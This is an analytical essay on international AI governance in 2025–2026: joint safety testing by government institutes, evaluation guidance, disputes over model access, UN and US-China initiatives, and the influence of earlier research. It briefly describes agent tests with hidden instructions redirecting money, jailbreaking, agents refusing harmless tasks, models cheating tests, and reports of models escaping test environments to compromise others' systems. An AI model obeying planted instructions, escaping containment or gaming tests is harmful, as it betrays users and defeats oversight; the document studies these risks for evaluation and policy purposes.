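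The American, British and Singaporean institutes deliberately gave the same model different instructions for a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. With a pass mark of 80, it would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. Governments therefore need to agree on how to run a test before they can agree on a pass mark.

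Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, say they translated 699 English prompts into up to nine languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model marked the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its marks.

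Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In five languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues treat these results as indicative, because the tests relied on a single run per language and few human reviewers. Translation also made some prompts less realistic, for example by leaving an English name in the middle of a Telugu sentence.

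The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report in detail. They gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, of three types:

- In a malicious task, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
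- In a hijacked task, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not carry out that instruction.
- In a careless task, the user overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of the messages to be posted. The agent passed if it finished the task without causing harm or asked for clarification.

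One agent passed 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other 23 percent. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best results had reached about 99 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference in safety, though agents may well be harder to make safe. Seah and colleagues also failed an agent when it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools in a careless task. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, so the low pass rate is partly due to incompetence.

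The AI models that marked the agents' work were also unreliable. Their marks differed from human reviewers' marks in 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. In one case, the user told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI markers classified the request as harmless.

Britain led the part on hacking, in which UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office gave two open-source models standard hacking exercises under different settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text a model could produce in each attempt led to almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

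The joint work has continued on a smaller scale. Singapore AISI (2026) describes a follow-up with the Korean institute on whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them.

None of the three exercises covered chemical or biological weapons, which ministers had named in Seoul as severe dangers. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the American government set up its own task force to test models for such dangers, with members from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Governments have good reason to keep the details of such tests secret, since a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. As a result, the Network has had the most practice at cooperating on the less sensitive risks.

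### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement on evaluations, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Evaluators should do the following:

- set clear objectives before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- fit the settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its normal one
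- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic
- take different languages and cultures into account

Most of this is good practice in any science, so it is unsurprising that ten governments agreed on it. The members and the companies they consulted had not settled five harder questions, including what evaluators should do first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how much information to publish, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

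They also had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. This is the question closest to the Network's original purpose. For example, a tester can measure a model's knowledge of chemistry precisely without learning whether that knowledge makes an attack more likely.

Three members published papers on the open questions by July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or let developers train for the test. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. They could then start with light tests and go deeper only if those found something.

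### The guidance of July 2026

The Network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported on 23 July. It is for third-party evaluators, who assess models on behalf of governments and businesses, and it covers tests that software can mark automatically. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* takes an evaluator through these steps:

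1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose existing tests that fit this purpose. Check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, that they have enough questions, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
3. Mark every model's answers in the same way. When looking for a model's best performance, adapt the instructions to that model, because one that misunderstands the instructions may seem less capable than it is.
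4. Use separate questions for improving the instructions and for the final result.
5. Start with small runs, and keep full records of the model version, settings, questions and answers.
6. Compare automatic marks with human ones on a sample, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated, refused to answer or noticed that it was in a test.
7. Report how uncertain the results are.

The fourth step prevents what the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until the model does well on certain questions may end up with wording that works only for those questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70 to 80 percent of the questions for improving the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

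With 1,000 questions, an evaluator might use 5 for the first look, 745 for improving the instructions and 250 for the result. Using separate questions for the result makes it fairer but less precise. If the model gets 80 percent of the 250 questions right, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 if all 1,000 were used. The Network therefore adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage split, and that an evaluator with a very large set can reserve a smaller share for improving the instructions.

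The guidance has no legal force. It is advice on what evaluators "should" do, and the Network neither inspects nor certifies them. The guidance could gain some influence through European law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as the Network notes in a footnote, requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold up in real conditions. A company could cite the guidance to show that it tests its models properly, but the code does not oblige a regulator to accept that.

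The guidance is also narrow. According to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), it does not cover how to build new tests or interpret the results. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These are some of the most useful methods for judging severe risks. The Network plans to work on agents next.

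The Network refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, a draft US government guide, for many details. The United States therefore had considerable influence over the methods, even though it took no part in the two largest joint tests.

### The dispute over British access

An agreed method is of little use to an institute that cannot get the model. Britain faced this problem in September 2026.

The American government had been taking more control over new models for some months. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic then withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to extend access to others, including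 foreign partners.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days earlier. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says that a British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

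The official reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern if a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, and the request was for a delay, not a permanent ban. But testing before release is less valuable when an institute gets a model late, because the institute has less chance to find a problem while the company can still fix it easily.

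The dispute was short. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report the next day, without confirmation from the president's representatives or either company. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that Britain was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation.

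The partnership arguably survived, since Britain seems to have regained its access in under three weeks, but this happened because the American government changed its mind. Britain had no enforceable right to test the models, because the companies had let it do so voluntarily. A senior American official told Politico that the policy had been to review every new frontier model first. If so, British access already depended on American consent before the public heard about it.

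The Network had no formal part in any of this, although one of its members had restricted what another could test. Its members have never promised one another access to models. Their joint tests mostly avoided the problem by using models that anyone could download, but the most capable models cannot be downloaded, and most come from American companies. Britain is a close American ally and has what Bloomberg called the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so if it could lose access, Kenya or Singapore can hardly count on having it.

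The EU is in a somewhat stronger position, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market so it can evaluate them. That right comes from the size of the market and does not depend on the Network. The right is less useful before a model's release, and a company can avoid it by not selling the model in Europe.

A more centralised organisation would not necessarily have done better, because it could have guaranteed access only if the United States had agreed in advance to give up control over its companies' models. Cihon and colleagues had warned that the interests of the leading states might be the real obstacle to governing AI, and this dispute fits that warning well.

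Germany will soon face the same dependence. In June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create an AI Security Institute to analyse advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. By September, four cities were competing to host it, but the government had not settled what the institute would be allowed to do. The industry association Bitkom wanted it to concentrate on threats to national security and technological independence, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare too. Wählisch argued that the institute needed a formal process for getting dangers addressed once it found them, including a decision on which authority could order a company to act.

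### Outside the standards bodies

In 2019, Cihon wanted common ways of measuring AI capabilities and expected an international standard to provide them. The Network has started working on common methods without SC 42.

Several researchers had expected the institutes and the standards bodies to work together. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) thought the institutes would probably contribute their work to ISO, IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union, and that their expertise and funding would make standards better and quicker to write. Kristina Fort developed the idea in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, which builds on Cihon's report and acknowledges his comments. Fort argued that the institutes combine technical knowledge with government authority, already cooperate across borders,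 and can bring together domestic companies and researchers.

Fort compared three groups that could write standards for advanced AI, and judged how quickly each could respond to change, how legitimate others would find it and how much expertise it had.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
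| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how models work |

The Seoul countries could agree quickly because they have similar values, but China and others might reject standards they had no part in writing. Fort suggested that the institutes could later submit such standards to SC 42 to make them international. Most institutes would have needed more staff and wider mandates to do this, since in 2024 only the American one had a clear role in standards.

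Talks between the United States and China would aim mainly to build trust. China had no official safety institute, but Fort named the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as doing similar work. American suspicion of China's role in standards was the main obstacle.

The institutes would have a smaller role in SC 42, where national standards bodies represent their countries. An institute could only advise its national body or get one of its experts onto a working group. In August 2024, SC 42 had 39 participating members, including every country with an institute. Fort rated the committee's expertise as low because its members are general standards organisations. That seems too harsh, since they can nominate outside specialists and several leading AI companies now take part. But Fort was right to worry that companies could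 dominate the work.

The Network has carried out the first part of Fort's plan for the Seoul countries, but not the last. A small group of mostly rich democracies wrote common guidance on testing 20 months after its first meeting, which is less time than a new ISO standard usually takes. By December 2026, however, the Network had announced no formal link with SC 42 and no plan to submit the guidance to it. In July, UK AISI mentioned standards bodies only as one of the groups the institutes would have to coordinate with.

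There are good arguments for keeping the guidance outside SC 42 for now. ISO usually revises its standards every five years, and in that time a test can go from too hard for any model to too easy for all of them. The Network can change its guidance whenever its members agree. The guidance is also free, unlike most ISO standards.

But because SC 42 has not voted on the guidance, China has had no say in it and has little reason to adopt it, and it has no special status under trade law. A government that referred to it in a law would also be relying on a text that a small group can rewrite at any time. One compromise would be to submit the stable parts to SC 42, such as keeping full records and using separate questions for the final result, and leave the choice of tests to the Network.

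The small membership also has not brought the strict rules that the trade-off between breadth and depth would suggest. The Network left out China and most of the world, but its members accepted no obligation even to share models or test results with one another.

The network's work is also not yet the basis for the agreements between governments that Cihon hoped for. Two governments that follow the guidance carefully should now get similar scores for the same model, but each would still have to decide for itself whether that score means the model is too dangerous to release.

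## The wider set of institutions in 2025 and 2026, checked by the 2020 monitoring test

The Network does not include China or most developing countries, and it deals only with how to test AI models. Governments have taken other subjects, such as human rights, military use and poorer countries' access to AI, to a growing number of other bodies. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring such a group of bodies by asking whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they act as a catalyst by filling gaps. By the end of 2026 there were enough institutions to apply this test.

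### The G7 and the Council of Europe

The G7 started its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and that October it released guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both are voluntary. Since February 2025, developers have been able to describe how they follow the code by answering a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. This reporting framework was updated in May 2026. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian a month later did not mention the process. The leaders did have lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and one of their nine declarations dealt with protecting children online, including from unsuitable chatbots.

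The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. Countries that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report regularly to a conference of the parties.

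The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states can exempt activities that protect their national security. Each state also decides how to apply the principles to private companies, and no court or inspectorate checks the result. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The drafters produced a binding text that countries outside Europe would sign, but it omits much of what those countries might have refused.

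### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel with 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members spent three months on a preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026 and covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety.

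According to the panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought making them would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part. The Dialogue's mandate, according to the ITU, is to exchange good practice and build common approaches, so it cannot adopt rules. In their closing summary, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, called for more investment in computing power, data and skills in developing countries.

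Governments and other groups had already wanted different things from it during the preparations. In more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, the American representative, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption and economic growth, and the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

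Brookings researchers discussed the results with invited experts later that month. Several were cautiously positive, and more than one saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate beyond that, while the panel has a three-year term.

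### The Chinese and American groupings

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

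WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. According to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions gives it power over a government or company. Experts at the Brookings discussion noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more a display than a commitment. They suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

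The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Its non-binding founding declaration had 24 signatories by June 2026. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. At least one government therefore saw no need to choose between them, although some of the experts worried that the two groupings would divide AI governance into American and Chinese camps.

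### The agreements of autumn 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also began to deal with each other directly on AI. In May 2026 they agreed to start talks on safety practices. Both then signed a set of principles for emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

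The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

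Four days after Xi's September visit ended, the White House concluded its voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. The accord involves only one government, but the companies matter far beyond the United States. All of them except SpaceX had signed the Seoul commitments, and so had xAI. The accord adds an outside auditor and a timetable, but has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

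### Conflict

Two rules contradict each other if nobody can obey both. They conflict more weakly if someone can obey both, but obeying one defeats the purpose of the other. Applying this test to pairs of rules gives the following results.

| Rules compared | Can someone obey both? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct and UNESCO's ethics recommendation | Yes, since both are general and voluntary | No conflict |
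| Europe's planned quality management standard and ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, with extra work | Some duplication |
| WAICO's aim of wider access to AI and American limits on chip exports | In part | Opposed aims |
| The Network members' plan to share information about models and the American request to withhold models from Britain | In part | One undermined the other for under three weeks |
| The European Commission's right to examine models on its market and a similar American request aimed at the EU | No | Contradiction, if it happens |

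The last case is hypothetical. The US government's request in September concerned new models and a British institute with no legal right to see them. If the US government asked a company to deny the Commission access to a model already on sale in Europe, the company would have to refuse the request or break EU law.

The dispute over chips is growing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its limits on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A data centre in Indonesia that wants American chips may therefore have to turn those customers away, even though Indonesia belongs to an organisation that wants to widen access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes the meeting left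 unresolved.

This pattern differs from the one Cihon and colleagues had looked for, in which the rules of international bodies clash, as with the ozone and climate treaties. In AI, the international texts rarely clash because they require so little, and the serious conflicts arise where a national government uses its control over chips or models.

The largest comparison of texts, a Cambridge project described in *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in total, from nine international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. It also found agreement on priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but disagreement about methods. The researchers had reason to expect fragmentation along geopolitical lines instead.

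Transparency is Turbov's main example. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to review AI systems before they are used, while ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense locally, and the G20 relies on shared principles. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. On this view, governments can cooperate without adopting the same rules, and their agreement should survive diplomatic disputes because they did not have to negotiate it.

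The documents can show that the bodies share a goal, but not that their methods achieve it. For example, a person who learns that software rejected their loan application cannot contest the decision unless someone is required to hear the complaint. The study also covers only priorities, where one would expect the least conflict. It did not measure whether the bodies refer to one another, so it provides little evidence about how the parts of the regime complex are connected.

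### Coordination

Institutions can coordinate weakly, by using one another's definitions and ideas, or strongly, by accepting compliance with one rule as compliance with another. Weak coordination is now common. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act both define an AI system nearly as the OECD does, and the update to the G7's reporting framework came with an effort to spread the OECD's classification of AI incidents.

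*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of tracing these links. An "anchor" is an instrument that others build on, and a "hook" is one that attaches to it. The same instrument can be both. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for other instruments on risk management, but a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The draft report behind this scheme, *Decoding AI Governance*, also sorts instruments into layers from abstract to practical, and counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020.

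This resembles the network analysis that Cihon and colleagues proposed, though it relies on judgement rather than citation counts. Experts who discussed the draft in April 2026 thought the OECD's principles and definition came closest to being a universal anchor. By the 2020 test, that would make the OECD the natural coordinator. The experts also warned that calling too many instruments anchors would make the term useless.

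Strong coordination is much rarer. The clearest case is in Europe, where the EU intends to implement the Council of Europe's convention through the AI Act. The April group thought a careful comparison would show firms that following any one of the American risk management framework, the G7 code or ISO/IEC 42001 largely satisfies the other two, but regulators do not have to accept such a comparison. The group saw mutual recognition between countries as a goal that still required common terms, benchmarks and ways of checking compliance.

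AI incident reporting systems can each define an incident differently, so the same event might appear in one record and be missing from another. New York and California have started to coordinate their definitions, but no international body does this for everyone. Suppose a model breaks out of a test in California and damages a hospital's computers in Asia. Its developer might have to report this under California law, which covers four categories of risk, and separately under the EU's code of practice. The developer could also describe the event in its voluntary report to the OECD. The US government might alert the Chinese government through the new channel if both agree that the incident is serious enough.

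Even one government can have trouble coordinating its own work. The American testing centre CAISI has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release. A June 2026 executive order created a separate, voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of early access and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was not clear whether the two arrangements would connect.

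The April and July discussions are a small substitute for the survey of practitioners that Cihon and colleagues wanted. The participants were invited and spoke anonymously, so their views may not be typical, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings. Still, they agreed with the documents on the main point. They thought governments differed more in their language and procedures than in their goals, and that the cost of reconciling overlapping requirements fell hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

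### Catalyst

The 2020 analysis identified gaps in the governance of autonomous weapons, AI-enabled cyberwarfare, and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which international law did not clearly cover or on which states had made little progress. A gap counts as closed once an institution has adopted a rule that sets out who must do what, and as only partly closed if there is just an agreed principle or a channel for talks.

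| Gap in 2020 | Main step by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement | Partly closed |
| Cyberattacks with AI | US-China channel for incidents | Barely closed |
| HLMI | Scientific reports by international experts | Better understood, but open |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for controls on autonomous weapons in July 2026, seven years after campaigners had lost patience with the talks in Geneva. The agreement between Trump and Xi is important because a rule on these weapons would need both the United States and China, and neither had joined the earlier ban on landmines. But Bessent described the agreement both as a requirement that humans take part in any military decision that AI makes and as a ban on starting any major military operation without a human. A commander who orders an attack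 and then lets drones choose their own targets would break the first rule but follow the second. It is hard to know which rule the two governments meant until they publish a text.

The incident channel could prevent a cyberattack by a runaway model from being mistaken for an attack by a state. That is valuable, but the channel doesn't forbid anything or require anyone to secure a model. The two sides also disagree about the source of the danger. Bessent defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

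In the name of the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the meetings a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The name is therefore not evidence that the third gap is closing too. Governments have much better information about advanced AI than in 2020, from both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. However, no international rule specifies what a developer should do as it approaches HLMI, and the EU's rules for the most capable models apply only to those on the European market.

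The UN panel said that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late, much the same problem Maas had described with the Collingridge dilemma. The panel also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months between the first Global Dialogue and the second.

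Cihon and colleagues asked whether existing bodies would fill gaps on their own initiative. The most notable steps on weapons and cyberattacks came from two heads of state. Two leaders may act more quickly than 193 countries can negotiate, but the other 191 countries had no part in these steps, and either leader could abandon them.

### One body or many, again

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, recall that OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence in spring 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded because AI involved too many problems and too many kinds of actor, and the great powers trusted one another too little.

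Klein and Patrick expected a regime complex to perform four functions. By 2026 several bodies were working on three of them: scientific understanding, norms and standards, and sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. For the fourth, collective security, there was little besides the new US-China agreements. Governments have thus built the most in the areas where they risk the least. Two of the drawbacks that Klein and Patrick foresaw have also appeared. One is duplication, as with WAICO's plan to harmonise standards that SC 42 and others already write. The other is that rivals create competing organisations, a danger Klein and Patrick illustrated with the governance of cyberspace.

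Other authors consider this structure acceptable or even desirable. A 2025 Brookings report on network architecture recommended expanding the distributed system instead of consolidating it, so that each task could involve the people it needed. The 2026 work on anchors and hooks builds on that idea and argues that rules can be compatible without being identical. CFR goes further and treats incompatible national rules as a fact that companies must learn to navigate, and sees an advantage for those that do it well. This advice is useful to a large company with a legal department, but the April discussion suggests that a small company or a public hospital would find it harder to follow.

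Klein and Patrick also worried that a regime complex has no coordinator. One expert at the July discussion suggested the UN for this role. Others doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving freely available models. The two countries agreed on their incident channel two months later. This gives the UN something to build on, though neither country has proposed opening the channel to others.

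On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, revived the case for a central body in a narrower form. They called for an international body to oversee AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters, it would set standards for containing these systems during testing and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Some models had recently escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised other people's systems, and the scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough.

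Containment is a better subject for a central body than most, because good rules in 33 countries offer little protection if a model escapes from a laboratory in the 34th. The proposal also avoids the old objection that AI is too varied for one institution. Its two parts, a register and a containment standard, would need very different powers. A few willing governments could start the register, which would be useful even if incomplete. The containment standard is what Cihon called an enforced standard, because compliance takes developers time and mainly protects outsiders. To enforce it, the body would need inspectors with access to the laboratories, and most of the important ones are in two countries.

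The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. But the Act has little power over a company that tests a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures, not signs of a threat to human survival. A containment standard is also supposed to prevent engineering failures, so his argument is a stronger objection to the more dramatic fears about AI than to the proposal.

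The British government has taken a more cautious approach, proposing an agreement with no new organisation to enforce it. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of the technology.

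China and the United States both belong to the G20, an advantage Jelinek and colleagues cited when they proposed a G20 committee in 2020. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI. He said so to leaders in Shenzhen eleven days before Burnham's announcement, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A statement of principles could still win American support, as the New Delhi declaration did. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, especially if the people doing the checking come from another country.

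## Whether the early analyses influenced governments

Britain's planned compact would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks, and Cihon's 2019 report contains similar ideas. This similarity does not by itself show that governments took the early researchers' advice, because researchers can be right about the future without any official having read their work. Officials can also follow advice that turns out to be wrong, so a report's influence has to be judged separately from its accuracy.

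A text that influences governments usually leaves evidence. Official papers may cite it or repeat its wording, its authors may advise governments or work for them, and a policy may include an idea found in few other places. There is such evidence at the United Nations and in the American standards agency, but little in the events that led to Bletchley Park.

### Cihon's words in a UN paper

The clearest trace of the early analyses is in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). A working group of more than 40 UN bodies, led by the ITU and UNESCO, prepared the white paper. Two of its paragraphs, on technical standards, follow the summary of Cihon's report so closely that coincidence seems very unlikely.

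| Cihon, 2019 | UN white paper, 2024 |
|---|---|
| "a path towards effective global solutions" | "a path towards effective global solutions" |
| "numerous industries including autonomous vehicles and nuclear energy" | "numerous industries, including autonomous vehicles and nuclear energy" |
| "explainability, robustness, and fail-safe design" | "explainability, robustness and fail-safe design" |
| "They can also affect the larger context" | "They can also affect the larger context" |

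Neither paragraph credits Cihon. The drafters may have used his report directly, or another text that had borrowed from it. He had also made the case to a UN audience in a July 2019 article for United Nations University.

Cihon left the ITU aside, but the UN white paper puts it first among its examples of standards development. The UN paragraphs mention standards for AI research but omit Cihon's warning that market forces would not be enough to spread them. They also omit his distinction between network and enforced standards.

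The white paper's main recommendations include a shared toolbox of existing UN instruments, more AI expertise among UN staff, and trial environments for developing common methods of risk assessment. They do not include Cihon's most demanding proposal, a safety standard for AI laboratories, so his wording reached the heads of the UN's organisations without it.

The Board was also one of two bodies that Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2020 to review whether scattered AI governance was working. The white paper is a review of sorts, based partly on a survey and interviews within the UN, but it covers which useful instruments and functions the UN already had, not whether the rules of different bodies conflicted. It concluded that AI governance should be distributed among several organisations. That agrees with the more cautious side of the 2020 analysis, but one would also expect it from 40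 organisations asked about their own work.

### Other citations

Outside the UN, the evidence of influence comes mostly from researchers who write for governments. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* draws on Cihon's report, which shows that specialists still found the report useful in 2024, but not that any institute followed it.

Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) cites Maas's 2018 work on how states limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote the report for RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the American government. In the 1960s, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but only ten have acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Vermeer uses the case to argue that shared norms matter and that physical materials are easier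 to control than knowledge. Here, Maas's research on arms control influenced the debate about AI, but the 2020 analysis did not.

The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, lists Cihon's report in its online library. A listing is weaker evidence of influence than a citation, because it shows only that someone thought the report worth cataloguing. Academic citation counts are also limited evidence of influence on governments, since scholars cite one another whether or not officials read their work.

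### The authors and their colleagues in government

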